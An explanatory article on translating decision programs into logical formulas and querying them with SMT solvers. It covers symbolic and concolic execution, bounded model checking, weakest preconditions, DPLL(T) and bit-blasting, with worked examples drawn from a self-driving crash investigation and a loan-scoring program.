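# Encoding a decision program as a logical formula, so that an SMT solver can answer questions about its behaviour

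## Decision programs, logical formulas and solvers

A decision program is software that takes in data about a situation and returns a decision, such as whether to brake or whether to grant a loan. Since a program is a precise set of instructions, one can translate it into a logical formula that relates its inputs to its outputs. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can then work out whether any values make that formula true. This lets a person settle questions about the program by proof, including questions about situations that never arose.

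*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) applies its version of the method to a simulated crash. A self-driving car reaches a junction where another car has the right of way and is signalling a right turn. The self-driving car enters the junction, the other car goes straight ahead instead of turning, and they collide. The self-driving car is at fault because it lacked the right of way, but how serious the fault is depends on why it entered. The crash is consistent with three explanations. The software may be designed to move off when another car's signal suggests a clear road, as many human drivers do. It may be reckless and move off whatever the signal, or someone may have built it to cause collisions, say for insurance fraud. The investigator therefore wants to know what the car would have done if the other car had signalled differently. The first kind of software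 would have kept the car still for at least one other signal, while the other two would have sent it forward regardless.

The obvious approach is to rerun the program with the signal changed. This works for the signal alone, because it has three settings and the crash already covers one, leaving only two to run. Positions are harder to cover. The log put the other car at 1.376 along one axis, and an investigator might reasonably ask about any position from 1.0 to 1.5. If the program stores that position as a 32-bit floating-point number, the range contains 4,194,305 distinct values. At 64 bits, it contains more than two quadrillion. Each run tests only one value, so even if the car moves in a million runs, it might still stay put at an untried value. If the other car's angle and speed can also vary, the number of combinations is the product of the counts for each input.

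A formula can cover the range in one go. Take an invented rule, far simpler than real driving code: the car moves if the other car is signalling right and is more than 5 metres away, and otherwise it waits. Write s for the signal, d for the distance and m for the decision (1 for move, 0 for wait). The whole rule is then

(s = right ∧ d > 5 ∧ m = 1) ∨ (¬(s = right ∧ d > 5) ∧ m = 0)

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Suppose the investigator asks whether the car ever moves when the other car is signalling left from somewhere between 5 and 50 metres away. That amounts to adding s = left ∧ 5 ≤ d ≤ 50 ∧ m = 1 to the rule. The left half of the rule needs s = right and the right half needs m = 0, so no values make the combination true. The answer is no, for every distance in the range, including all the ones nobody would have thought to try. The formula for a real program, known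 as its decision formula and written Π, has the same shape and is much longer.

### Satisfiable, valid, decidable

A *variable* is a name for an unknown value, such as d. A *formula* is a statement that is true or false once every variable in it has a value, such as d > 5 ∧ d < 10, where ∧ means "and". A formula is *satisfiable* if at least one choice of values makes it true, and such a choice is called a *satisfying assignment*. For example, d > 5 ∧ d < 10 is satisfiable because d = 7 makes it true, but d > 5 ∧ d < 3 is unsatisfiable. A formula is *valid* if every choice of values makes it true, such as d > 5 → d > 3, where → means "if … then".

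Solvers look for satisfying assignments, which seems to leave them unable to establish that something holds in all cases. The way round this is to negate the formula first. Microsoft's *Propositional Logic*, a page in the guide to the company's solver Z3, sets out the reasoning. If F is true for every choice of values, then ¬F is false for every choice, and so ¬F has no satisfying assignment. The converse holds too: if nothing satisfies ¬F, then no choice makes F false, and so every choice makes it true. Hence:

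F is valid exactly when ¬F is unsatisfiable.

To prove d > 5 → d > 3, for instance, one asks the solver for a number that is greater than 5 but not greater than 3. There is none, so the formula is valid. For d > 3 → d > 5, the solver can return d = 4, which is greater than 3 but not greater than 5. The failed proof thus provides a counterexample without further work.

Asking whether the car in the crash would have moved wherever the other car stood in this range amounts to asking whether a formula is valid. The solver searches for a position in the range at which the car does not move. If it proves that there is none, the car moves for every position in the range. An assignment in which the car moves shows only that the formula is satisfiable, and most satisfiable formulas are not valid.

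Whether a formula is valid also depends on the *theory* that fixes what its symbols mean. The formula x + 1 > x is valid if x is an ordinary integer, but not if x is a signed 32-bit integer, the kind most programs use, because adding 1 to the largest such integer, 2³¹ − 1, wraps round to the smallest, −2³¹. De Moura and Bjørner (2011), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, show the same effect in a routine that searches a sorted array. The routine finds a midpoint by adding two positions and halving the sum. When both positions are 2³⁰, the sum wraps round to a negative number, and the program tries to read outside the array. An analysis in the theory of bit-vectors (strings of bits of fixed width) finds this bug, which an analysis that treats the positions as ordinary integers misses. Learned models rely heavily on floating-point arithmetic, so soid, the tool that Judson and colleagues built,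 encodes its questions in QF_FPBV, a theory that combines floating-point numbers with bit-vectors. QF stands for "quantifier-free", meaning that the formulas contain no "for all" or "there exists".

A theory is *decidable* if some procedure always stops with the right answer for any formula in it. The theory of fixed-width numbers is decidable because they have finitely many settings, and a procedure could in principle try them all. The theory of whole numbers with both addition and multiplication is undecidable, since no procedure settles every formula about them. Even a decidable theory can take too long to solve. A formula with n true/false variables has 2ⁿ possible combinations of values, and finding one that works is an NP-complete problem, which every known algorithm is too slow to solve in the worst case. Formulas that arise in practice are often easier, and de Moura and Bjørner report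 that by 2011 solvers could handle true/false formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables.

A general procedure can decide any formula in a decidable theory, but none can tell whether an arbitrary program will loop forever. Judson and colleagues therefore stop every run after a maximum number of steps. They argue that a driving decision is useful only if it comes within some time window, and that failing to decide by then itself counts against the program.

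### The two tools from the outside

Symbolic execution runs a program with some inputs left open, representing each open input by a symbol that stands for any value it could take. The user chooses which inputs to leave open and can also supply a starting restriction, such as "the other car is between 1.0 and 1.5". The tool returns a list with one entry for each path through the code that it explored. Each entry contains a path constraint, which is true of exactly those inputs that send the program down that path, and the path's outputs, written in terms of the symbols. For the invented rule above, one entry would pair "s = right ∧ d > 5" with "m = 1". Joining all the entries with "or" gives Π. The published soid experiments used KLEE-Float, a symbolic execution tool for C programs that handles floating-point arithmetic.

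An SMT solver determines whether a first-order formula is satisfiable "with respect to some logical theory", as Barrett and Tinelli's survey *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* defines the task. It reports that the formula is satisfiable, usually with a satisfying assignment, or that it is unsatisfiable. On a hard formula it may also run out of time or stop without an answer, in which case the investigator learns nothing either way. The assignment is often as useful as the verdict. For someone investigating a crash, it describes a concrete situation in which the program behaves in the way being asked about, with the other car at a particular spot showing a particular signal. The solver inside soid is Z3.

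### From debugging to cross-examination

Symbolic execution is about fifty years old. Boyer, Elspas and Levitt's *SELECT* (1975) was an experimental system, meant as a compromise between automated program proving and the ad hoc debugging of the day. In the same year, King (1975) described EFFIGY, an interactive system for testing and debugging. King's better-known article, *Symbolic execution and program testing* (1976), describes the idea much as people still do, as executing a program in the usual way but with symbols for arbitrary values in place of the normal inputs. It also identifies conditional branches as the place where the difficult and interesting issues arise, which is still true.

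Solvers took longer to become practical. Theorem-proving systems had used early SMT solvers since the late 1970s, but de Moura, in a foreword to Kroening and Strichman's textbook *Decision Procedures* (2016), traces the big gains to a new generation of solvers for true/false formulas, especially Chaff, from 2001. Problems that had been out of reach could now be solved in seconds. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2018) reports that Microsoft has run symbolic execution tools around the clock on many of its applications since 2008. During the development of Windows 7, these tools found nearly 30% of the bugs discovered by file fuzzing (feeding a program malformed files), and other methods had missed the bugs they found.

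Nearly all of this work looked for bugs, mostly before release. Judson and colleagues proposed using the same pair of tools after a program has done harm, to find out what kind of decision-making produced it. They presented the method at a computer science and law symposium in Boston in March 2024, and a second paper that year, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues' *soid* (2024), describes the tool. The investigator starts from the program's logs, picks the moment that mattered, asks a question, and uses the answer to decide what to ask next, as a lawyer does with a witness. People still have to choose the questions and decide what the answers imply about blame.

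### How this differs from proof, testing and statistical explanation

Judson and colleagues agree that it would be better to prove a program correct before anyone relies on it, but they think this will often fail, for three reasons. The general problem is undecidable. Where a proof is possible, it may need more computing power than anyone will pay for. And somebody has to define "correct", which for hiring, sentencing or driving leads to disputes about law and policy. The last problem looks like the hardest to overcome, because faster computers will not resolve it. In the soid paper, for example, they decline to call even the reckless car incorrect as such, since in an emergency, hanging back at the junction might do more harm than a minor crash.

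The two approaches are logically closer than this suggests, because "Would the car have moved in every one of these situations?" is itself a small verification problem, and soid solves it with verification tools. They differ in who supplies the property and how much it has to cover. With soid, the investigator writes the property after the event, and it covers only a limited range of situations close to one that happened. The investigator does not need to believe that either answer is the correct one.

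Testing is cheaper than any of this and copes with much larger programs. Its weakness is rare cases. Baldoni and colleagues give a short C function with two 32-bit inputs, a and b, and a built-in check that fails when

2(a + b) − 4 = 0 ∧ a ≠ 0 ∧ b = 0.

In ordinary arithmetic that means a = 2 and b = 0, one pair out of 2⁶⁴, so random tests will almost certainly never hit it. Symbolic execution produces the condition above, and a solver returns the pair. But the function is tiny, and according to the same survey, exhaustive symbolic execution is unlikely to scale beyond small applications. Judson and colleagues likewise concede that their approach is much more computationally complex than testing.

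Statistical explanation is the other obvious alternative. These methods typically take a learned model, such as a decision tree trained on medical records, and look for a few small or varied changes to the inputs that would have altered its output. Judson and colleagues object that a model can work correctly while the software around it does not. In their example, a program computes a patient's body mass index, passes it to a decision tree and reports a health risk. The code is written for kilograms and metres, but the data are in pounds and inches. For someone who weighs 180 pounds and is 70 inches tall, the index should be about 25.8, but the program computes 0.037. The tree classifies that number as it should, but the program can still report a high-risk patient as low risk, and examining the tree alone would not reveal the error.

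This example shows two separate advantages. The first comes from analysing the code as it actually runs, from raw input to final decision. Catching the units bug requires this, though a tester who ran the whole program on patients of known risk could also have caught it. The second is the solver's coverage. Judson and colleagues asked whether any weight would have put this patient in the high-risk group. If the solver finds the corresponding formula unsatisfiable, it has proved that no such weight exists, which a tester could not do by trying a thousand weights and never seeing "high risk".

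## How symbolic execution turns a program into a formula

A solver proves facts about a formula, and its proof answers a question about a program only if the formula matches the code. Symbolic execution builds the formula one statement at a time. A small loan program shows every step. The program takes an applicant's income and debt, both in thousands, and their number of late payments. It outputs 1 if it approves the loan and 0 if it refuses.

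```
score = income - 2 * debt
if late_payments > 2:
    score = score - 20
if score >= 50:
    approve = 1
else:
    approve = 0
```

### Following the code with symbols

The user marks all three inputs as symbols: x for the income, y for the debt and n for the number of late payments. Judson and colleagues divide a program's inputs into environment variables, such as another car's position, and state variables, which hold what the program stored earlier. Either kind can be symbolic. The environment variables keep their values until the program has decided, because soid does not model how the road would change in the meantime.

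From then on the engine (the tool that carries out the symbolic execution) maintains a *symbolic state*. As Baldoni and colleagues define it, the state consists of:

- the next statement to execute;
- the *symbolic store*, which gives the current value of each program variable as an expression built from symbols and ordinary numbers;
- the *path constraint* for the route taken so far, π. At the start π is just "true", since every input gets that far.

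An assignment changes the store but not π. At the first line of the loan program, the engine looks up income and debt, finds x and y, and records the score as x − 2y. If the user had fixed the debt at 20 instead of leaving it symbolic, the engine would record the score as x − 40.

Branches add conditions to π. At the first "if", the engine rewrites the condition in terms of the symbols, which gives n > 2, and calls the solver twice, to check whether π ∧ n > 2 is satisfiable and whether π ∧ ¬(n > 2) is. If only one is satisfiable, the program can only go that way, so the engine follows that side and adds its condition to π. If both are, the engine forks by copying the state, adding n > 2 to π in one copy and n ≤ 2 in the other, and continuing with each separately. Nothing restricts n yet, so it forks here. The first copy subtracts 20, so its score becomes x − 2y − 20, while the score in the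 second is still x − 2y.

Both copies now reach the line that compares the score with 50. The source code is the same for both, but the condition comes out differently, because the score is a different expression in each. Each copy forks again, and after one more assignment all four have reached the end of the program. Writing a for the final value of "approve", the paths are:

| Path | Path constraint | Final score | Decision |
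|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n > 2 ∧ x − 2y − 20 ≥ 50 | x − 2y − 20 | a = 1 |
| 2 | n > 2 ∧ x − 2y − 20 < 50 | x − 2y − 20 | a = 0 |
| 3 | n ≤ 2 ∧ x − 2y ≥ 50 | x − 2y | a = 1 |
| 4 | n ≤ 2 ∧ x − 2y < 50 | x − 2y | a = 0 |

With machine integers, x − 2y − 20 ≥ 50 is not always equivalent to x − 2y ≥ 70, because the arithmetic can wrap round.

Most engines check at every branch whether any input can take each side. Others postpone these checks to save solver calls, so they spend time following paths that no input can take. Such a path doesn't change the meaning of the final formula, because its path constraint is false for every input.

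### From paths to Π

Judson and colleagues call the finished formula the program's decision logic. Their Definition 5.4, stripped of some labels, is

Π ≡ ⋁ᵢ (πᵢ ∧ eᵢ)

where the large ∨ joins one entry per path with "or", πᵢ is the path constraint at the end of path i, and eᵢ gives the values of the output variables there. In the full version Π also carries labels for the scenario, for the maximum number of steps, ℓmax, and for the behaviour the investigator is asking about. The behaviour determines how much goes into eᵢ, which covers only the variables that the question mentions and whatever those depend on. A question about approval alone needs just the value of a. For the loan program, then,

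Π = (n > 2 ∧ x − 2y − 20 ≥ 50 ∧ a = 1)
 ∨ (n > 2 ∧ x − 2y − 20 < 50 ∧ a = 0)
 ∨ (n ≤ 2 ∧ x − 2y ≥ 50 ∧ a = 1)
 ∨ (n ≤ 2 ∧ x − 2y < 50 ∧ a = 0).

The pseudocode for soid in the same paper joins the path constraints without the output terms, which would be a mistake if taken literally. An applicant with an income of 100, a debt of 20 and three late payments scores 100 − 40 − 20 = 40, so the program refuses them. Without the output terms, nothing in Π would connect a to the inputs, and a solver could report that the program might have approved them. To include the terms, Judson and colleagues have the user add an assumption, right after the program computes an output, that the output equals a fresh symbol. KLEE-Float then records that equation in the path constraint along with the branch conditions.

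Π allows exactly one decision for each applicant because of how forking works. A fork splits π into π ∧ b and π ∧ ¬b, where b is the branch condition, and every input that satisfies π satisfies exactly one of the two. Since this holds at every fork, each applicant satisfies exactly one of the four path constraints. This argument requires a deterministic program, which soid assumes, and an engine that has followed every feasible path. If the engine missed path 2, an applicant with three late payments and a low score would satisfy no part of Π. A solver looking for a refused applicant with three late payments would then wrongly report that none exists, and that result could be mistaken for a proof.

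### Starting from a scenario

The engine need not explore the whole program to answer a question about a limited range of situations. Definition 5.4 restricts the exploration by setting the initial path constraint π to the scenario, a formula that fixes or limits the inputs, instead of to "true".

For the refused applicant, π starts as x = 100 ∧ y = 20 ∧ n = 3. At the first branch, only n > 2 is feasible. At the second, the score is 40, so only the refusing side is feasible. The engine never forks, so Π has a single entry, with a = 0, and the execution amounts to an ordinary run of the program.

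Now suppose the investigator wants to know whether the late payments mattered, and starts from x = 100 ∧ y = 20 with n left open. The engine forks at the first branch. The score is 40 on one side and 60 on the other, so neither side forks again. After dropping the conditions that always hold, what remains is

Π = (x = 100 ∧ y = 20 ∧ n > 2 ∧ a = 0) ∨ (x = 100 ∧ y = 20 ∧ n ≤ 2 ∧ a = 1).

The four paths are now two, and we can see without a solver that the same applicant would have got the loan with two late payments or fewer. We can also restrict an input to a range. If the debt is 20, there are three late payments and the income is between 90 and 105, then the score is between 30 and 45, and every case follows the same path.

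The crash experiments show the same effect in real code. When Judson and colleagues fixed all the inputs to their logged values, the engine found 1 path. It found 3 when the other car's signal could vary, and 19 when that car's position could vary as well. Baldoni and colleagues point out that in bug-hunting, restricting the inputs too narrowly hides interesting paths. An investigator who asks only about the restricted range does not have this problem, since the paths left out have no bearing on the question. But a question about a wider range needs a new symbolic execution.

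In soid, the scenario has to be given to both the symbolic execution engine and the final solver query, and the tool does not pass it from one to the other automatically. The graphical interface for the crash handles this by writing the constraints into a C file before it starts the engine. Someone who does it by hand and gives the engine a narrower scenario than the solver will create the kind of gap described above.

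### Loops and the step limit

The loan program has no loops, but it would need one if it received a list of past payments and counted the late ones itself. If the list always covers twelve months, the loop test involves no symbols, so the engine repeats the loop body twelve times without forking on the test. (It may still fork on whether each payment was late, which is a separate problem on larger programs.) But if the length of the list is a symbol, the loop test forks on every pass, creating one path for an empty list, another for one month, another for two, and so on without limit.

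Baldoni and colleagues give the general pattern with a loop that reads a new input on each pass and continues as long as the input is positive. Calling the inputs α₁, α₂ and so on, the path that goes round exactly k times has the constraint

α₁ > 0 ∧ … ∧ αₖ > 0 ∧ αₖ₊₁ ≤ 0.

There is one such constraint for every k, so an engine that tried to follow them all would never finish.

The usual remedy is to cap the number of passes, which can miss later behaviour. Definition 5.4 instead caps the total number of steps at ℓmax. Every path ends after at most ℓmax steps, even if the program has not finished, and enters Π with the current values of its variables. A car that is still computing at the limit appears in Π as not yet having decided to move. If the engine discarded unfinished paths, Π would not cover these cases.

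### Memory and arrays

So far each variable has had a fixed place in the store. Real programs also use arrays and pointers, where the place can depend on an input. *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* (Bouras and Mechtaev, 2026) therefore makes the heap, the memory a program allocates as it runs, a separate part of the symbolic state.

Suppose the lender uses a cut-off of 50 in region 0 and 60 in region 1, and the program looks up the cut-off in a two-entry array. If the region r is a symbol, the engine cannot determine which entry the program will read. It can fork into two paths, one with r = 0 and a cut-off of 50, and the other with r = 1 and a cut-off of 60. It can also stay on one path and record the cut-off as ite(r = 0, 50, 60), where ite(c, t, f) means "t if c is true, otherwise f". Or it can keep the lookup in the formula as an array operation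 and rely on a solver that supports a theory of arrays. Writing to an unknown position is more complicated than reading from one, because any entry might have changed. If the program stores 5 at position r of a two-entry array of zeros, entry 0 becomes ite(r = 0, 5, 0) and entry 1 becomes ite(r = 1, 5, 0).

All three methods are exact, and with two entries they take little computation. But a pointer that might refer to any cell in memory causes an explosion in states that Baldoni and colleagues describe as intractable. Many engines therefore pick one concrete address and lose the paths that depend on the others. Mayhem, a tool for finding exploitable bugs, fixes the address of every write but keeps reads symbolic when the range of possible addresses is small, for example no more than 1,024.

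For soid there is a further complication. QF_FPBV, the theory it uses, has no arrays. KLEE-Float gets round this by converting arrays into bit-vectors, a step known as Ackermannization. In the standard version, each read from the array becomes a new variable. If one read uses position r and another uses position q, and v and w are the new variables, the converter adds the constraint

r = q → v = w,

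so that two reads of the same entry must agree. An array with k reads needs up to k(k − 1)/2 of these constraints. KLEE-Float also renames the affected inputs in the process, so soid adds equations that tie the new names back to the ones the investigator uses.

### Calls to code that is not available

A program may call code that the engine cannot follow, such as a library without source code or a service on another machine. Suppose the loan program gets the number of late payments from a credit bureau. The engine can make the call with concrete arguments and use the result, or someone can write a simplified model of the service. KLEE, for instance, has a model of a file system in which the user sets the number of files and their sizes. Such models take work to write, and they become outdated when the real system changes.

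The third option is to treat the call's result as a fresh symbol that can take any value of its type. If the call only returns a value, this covers every real possibility, but it also allows impossible ones. If the solver finds that no bureau response leads to an approval, then no real response does either. If it finds an approval, that approval may depend on a bureau response that could never occur.

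Bouras and Mechtaev give an example of such an impossible result. Their tool, Gordian, replaces sin x and cos x in a mathematical library with two free symbols, because solvers handle trigonometric functions badly. To reach a branch where the product of the two is negative, the solver might return a sine of 10 and a cosine of −1, which no angle has. Code written by a language model works backwards from such values to the closest real angle, here about 1.67 radians. An earlier branch requires an angle of at least 2, so Gordian moves to 2.0, where the sine is about 0.909 and the cosine about −0.416. Their product is negative, and running the original program confirms that the input reaches the branch. This final run makes the method safe for finding examples, but the method cannot show that no example exists. An investigator could therefore use it to support "the car might have stopped" but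 not "the car would always have moved".

### Concolic execution

The procedure described so far is often called static symbolic execution, because the engine never runs the program on real inputs. KLEE and similar engines copy the state at each fork, so they execute the instructions that paths share before the fork only once, but they may have to hold many states in memory. *From Program to Logic* (Godefroid and Lahiri, 2012) compares several other ways to translate code into logic. In principle, soid can work with any symbolic execution engine that writes its output in SMT-LIB, the common file format for solvers.

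*Concolic* execution, from "concrete" and "symbolic", runs the program on real inputs and collects the path constraint along the way. On the refused applicant, with inputs 100, 20 and 3, it would record n > 2 ∧ x − 2y − 20 < 50. The engine then negates the last condition and calls the solver to find inputs that satisfy n > 2 ∧ x − 2y − 20 ≥ 50. The solver might return 110, 20 and 3, which the program approves on a second run. Both sides of that branch are now covered, so the engine negates n > 2, and the solver might return 110, 20 and 0, which the program also approves. Negating the last condition of that run might give 80, 20 and 0, which the program refuses. The four runs cover all four paths, and joining their constraints and outputs gives the same Π as before.

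This saves solver calls, because a path the program has just taken is known to be feasible. The saving matters because constraint solving is still the primary bottleneck of symbolic execution, according to *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey of security applications. Every path also comes with a real case that anyone can rerun. When the program does something the engine cannot express as a formula, the run continues with the concrete value.

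Using the concrete result of an outside call can leave conditions out of the formula. Suppose the credit bureau returns 3 on the first run. The engine treats 3 as a constant, so the test on late payments adds nothing to the path constraint, and the engine never explores the other branch. The constraints it collects hold only for applicants for whom the bureau returns more than two late payments, but the formula doesn't include that condition. A related failure, called path divergence, occurs when the solver's new input does not follow the predicted path, for example because an outside function changed a value and the engine did not record the change. Baldoni and colleagues cite reported divergence rates of over 60% for SAGE, Microsoft's concolic tool.

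Concolic execution has nonetheless worked on some large decision programs. Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, apply it to tax and benefit rules written in Catala, a programming language designed for legal texts. Their small example has a tax rate of 20%, reduced to 10% for incomes up to $10,000 and to 15% for households with three or more children. The tool starts with no income and no children and generates four cases. One is a household with no income and three children, to which both reductions apply, and the rules don't determine which takes precedence. On the real rules for French housing benefits, which are 19,655 lines long including the accompanying specification, it generated 186,390 tests in under seven hours of computing time. Catala programs suit this method because they have no loops or recursion, which removes one of the worst obstacles. However, the tool cannot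 fully express operations on lists and dates, and runs some of them only on concrete values. Goutagny and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method less complete. That is reasonable for generating tests, but a Π assembled from those runs could have gaps wherever a rule depends on such an operation.

### Merging paths

A static engine can also reduce the number of paths by joining some of them up again. After the late-payment test, the loan program's two states have the same next statement and differ only in the score. The engine can merge them into one state with the score ite(n > 2, x − 2y − 20, x − 2y). The merged path constraint is n > 2 ∨ n ≤ 2, which is always true. The comparison with 50 then forks once instead of twice, and writing s for the merged score,

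Π = (s ≥ 50 ∧ a = 1) ∨ (s < 50 ∧ a = 0).

This Π is equivalent to the four-part version, but the case distinction has moved from the engine into the expression s, where the solver has to handle it. Baldoni and colleagues note that the larger expressions and extra solver calls can outweigh the benefit of having fewer states. A person reading the formula can also no longer match each entry to one route through the code.

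### Bounded model checking

*Bounded model checking* takes merging to its limit and puts all paths up to a given length into one formula from the start. Bjørner and de Moura (2014), in *Applications of SMT solvers to Program Verification*, explain the translation. One first unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and replaces each function call with the function's code. Then one gives a variable a new name every time the program assigns to it, so that each name has only one value. After that, every assignment can become an equation. For the loan program, with s₀ and s₁ for the score before and after the late-payment test, the result is

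s₀ = x − 2y
∧ (n > 2 → s₁ = s₀ − 20) ∧ (n ≤ 2 → s₁ = s₀)
∧ (s₁ ≥ 50 → a = 1) ∧ (s₁ < 50 → a = 0).

This formula is also equivalent to Π. Its size grows with the length of the unrolled code, whereas the path-by-path version grows with the number of paths. A program with ten independent "if" statements in a row has 1,024 paths but needs only ten pairs of implications. Building the formula also takes no solver calls.

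However, the solver receives the whole program at once, including the parts that the scenario rules out, and has to determine which combinations of branches are possible. The bound is also a limitation. Bounded model checkers typically look for bugs, using the solver to check whether any path of length at most k leads to one (Bloem, 2023, lecture slides). If the solver finds no such path, a longer one might still lead to a bug.

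### Weakest preconditions

One can also start from the outcome and work backwards. The *weakest precondition* of an outcome is the least restrictive condition on the inputs that guarantees it. To move back past an assignment, one replaces the assigned variable with the expression on the right-hand side. To move back past an "if", one requires that the condition for each side hold whenever the program takes that side. For the outcome "approve = 1", this gives:

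- before the comparison with 50: score ≥ 50;
- before the late-payment test: (n > 2 → score − 20 ≥ 50) ∧ (n ≤ 2 → score ≥ 50);
- at the start: (n > 2 → x − 2y − 20 ≥ 50) ∧ (n ≤ 2 → x − 2y ≥ 50).

The last line describes exactly the applicants whom the program approves. If we start from "approve = a" instead, without fixing the value of a, we get a formula equivalent to the whole of Π. Program verifiers use this kind of calculation to generate a formula that implies that the program meets its specification. Kunčak's *Converting Imperative Programs to Formulas* calls such a formula a verification condition.

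Working backwards keeps variables that don't affect the outcome out of the formula. But each "if" copies the current condition into both of its sides, so a careless implementation can double the size of the formula at every branch. Loops are a bigger difficulty because, unless they are bounded, they need an *invariant*, a statement that stays true on every pass. Bjørner and de Moura list inductive invariants among the typical requirements of verification systems. Supplying an invariant may be acceptable for a published algorithm, but an investigator examining a manufacturer's driving code would probably prefer a step limit.

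Judson and colleagues propose, as future work, using weakest preconditions to compute one large Π in advance that covers every possible execution of the program. All later questions could reuse it, but each would become harder to solve. Their timings suggest this could be worthwhile. When the other car's position could vary, symbolic execution took about 2.4 to 45 times as long as solving the final formula, and soid repeated it for every question. But those runs had only 19 paths because the scenario fixed nearly everything else. A Π computed in advance could not rely on any scenario, and for a program that reads positions, speeds and angles as floating-point numbers, it might be too large to solve, or even to build.

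## How an SMT solver decides the formula

To answer a question, a solver takes Π together with the conditions that the question adds. The combined formula is hard because its "and"s and "or"s can combine in exponentially many ways, and its basic statements, such as x − 2y ≥ 50, involve arithmetic. Most SMT solvers, including Z3, divide the work between two components. A *SAT solver* handles the and/or structure, treating each basic statement as a true/false variable. A *theory solver* handles the arithmetic, and receives only lists of statements that must all hold at once. The scheme that connects them is called DPLL(T), after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, whose algorithm from the early 1960s is the ancestor of modern SAT solvers. The T stands for whichever theory is in use.

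### DPLL(T) on the loan program

Suppose someone wants to know whether the loan program ever approves an applicant with an income of at most 60 and a debt of at least 10. For now, treat the inputs as ordinary integers. The relevant statements are:

- A: n > 2
- B: x − 2y − 20 ≥ 50
- C: x − 2y ≥ 50
- D: x ≤ 60
- E: y ≥ 10

The program approves an applicant if A and B hold, or if A fails and C holds. An equivalent way to write this, with the two limits added, is

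(¬A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ C) ∧ D ∧ E.

Each part between the "and"s is a *clause*, and a SAT solver has to make every clause true. The run goes as follows.

1. D and E are clauses on their own, so both must be true. Nothing forces the other variables, so the SAT solver guesses that A is true. The first clause then forces B to be true.
2. The theory solver receives n > 2, x − 2y − 20 ≥ 50, x ≤ 60 and y ≥ 10. The last three conflict, because with these limits the score after the deduction is at most 60 − 20 − 20 = 20. The solver adds the clause ¬B ∨ ¬D ∨ ¬E.
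3. Since D and E are true, B must now be false. The first clause then makes A false, and the second makes C true.
4. The theory solver finds another conflict, since x − 2y is at most 40 and C needs it to be at least 50. The solver adds ¬C ∨ ¬D ∨ ¬E.
5. Now B and C must both be false. The first clause requires A to be false and the second requires it to be true, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

Two arithmetic checks settled the question for infinitely many combinations of income and debt. If the question had allowed any debt of 0 or more, the check in step 4 would have succeeded, and the solver could have returned an income of 60 with no debt and no late payments. It could also have returned −7 late payments, because the formula doesn't exclude a negative count.

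The clause added in step 2 leaves out n > 2, which played no part in the conflict. In a larger formula, a clause that excluded only the exact combination just tried would allow the same conflict to recur with every setting of the irrelevant variables, and 30 such variables have about a billion settings. Theory solvers therefore try to return a small set of conflicting statements. For linear arithmetic, they can find one by adding inequalities. In step 2, x − 2y ≥ 70, −x ≥ −60 and 2y ≥ 20 add up to 0 ≥ 30. Many theory solvers also derive consequences before the SAT solver guesses. Such a solver could have derived from D and E alone that B and C are false, which would have made the guess in step 1 unnecessary.

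A formula can also mix theories. For example, it might state that r ≤ q ∧ q ≤ r and that an array has different entries at positions r and q. Each part is consistent by itself. The conflict appears only when the arithmetic solver derives r = q and passes this equation to the array solver. Exchanging equations like this lets separate theory solvers work on one formula.

### How the type of number changes the answer

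The proof above holds for ordinary integers. Suppose the lender's system instead stores numbers in 16 bits, which can represent values from −32,768 to 32,767. Consider an applicant with no income, no late payments and a debt of 20 million, which the program stores as 20,000 because it counts in thousands. Doubling the debt gives 40,000, which doesn't fit and wraps round to −25,536. The score is then 0 − (−25,536) = 25,536, and the program approves the loan. So the formula that was unsatisfiable over the integers has a satisfying assignment over 16-bit numbers. With 32 bits, doubling the debt causes this overflow only for debts above about a trillion.

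Fractions cause trouble at much more ordinary values. Imagine a program that adds two risk weights, u and v, and flags a case if u + v ≥ 0.8. Over the real numbers, 0.1 + 0.7 is exactly 0.8, so the program would flag the case. But double precision, the usual 64-bit format, can represent none of these three numbers exactly. The sum rounds to about 0.79999999999999993, while the stored version of 0.8 is about 0.80000000000000004, so the test fails. The formula

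u = 0.1 ∧ v = 0.7 ∧ ¬(u + v ≥ 0.8)

is therefore unsatisfiable over the reals and satisfiable over doubles. In 32-bit single precision, the sum happens to round up to the stored 0.8, and the test passes again. An investigator who encoded the double-precision program with real numbers could "prove" that it flagged a case it had let through.

Floating-point numbers also include infinities and NaN ("not a number"), the result of operations such as ∞ − ∞. Any size comparison with NaN is false. If the loan program used floats, a score of NaN would fail the test "score ≥ 50", and the program would refuse the applicant. But the score would not satisfy "score < 50" either. A floating-point version of Π must therefore use ¬(score ≥ 50) as the condition for refusal, or this applicant would match none of the paths.

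### Turning machine arithmetic into single bits

QF_FPBV (listed as QF_BVFP in the standard library of solver problems) avoids these errors because it gives every operation the meaning it has on the machine. Its fixed widths make it decidable, but trying every combination of values is impractical. At a billion combinations per second, three 32-bit inputs would take about 2.5 trillion years.

*Bit-blasting* gives a SAT solver the same problem in a form it can handle. Each 32-bit variable becomes 32 true/false variables, and each operation becomes a circuit that links them. Addition works column by column, as on paper. If a and b are the bits in one column and c is the carry from the column before, then

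sum bit = a ⊕ b ⊕ c
next carry = (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ c)

where ⊕ is true when exactly one of its two sides is true. In four bits, 0111 + 0001 gives 1000. Read as signed numbers, that is 7 + 1 = −8, so wraparound needs no special rule. For x − 2y, the circuit shifts the bits of y one place to the left to double it, flips every bit of the result, and adds that to x with an initial carry of 1.

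Each gate in the circuit then becomes a few clauses. A gate g that computes a ∧ b, for example, becomes

(¬g ∨ a) ∧ (¬g ∨ b) ∧ (g ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b).

After this the whole formula is a problem for the SAT solver, and no separate theory solver is necessary.

Multiplication needs a much larger circuit than addition. An adder needs one small block per column, so doubling the width doubles the circuit's size. A simple multiplier multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other, then adds the results. This can require 1,024 one-bit products at 32 bits and 4,096 at 64 bits.

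Floating-point addition needs several stages. To add 0.1 and 0.7, which a machine stores as roughly 1.6 × 2⁻⁴ and 1.4 × 2⁻¹, the circuit must shift the fraction of the smaller number three places to the right, add the fractions and round the result. When the inputs are symbols, the shift is unknown, so the circuit must cover every possible shift, along with infinities, NaN and the rounding of each result. This helps explain why questions about floating-point ranges took a lot of computation in the soid experiments.

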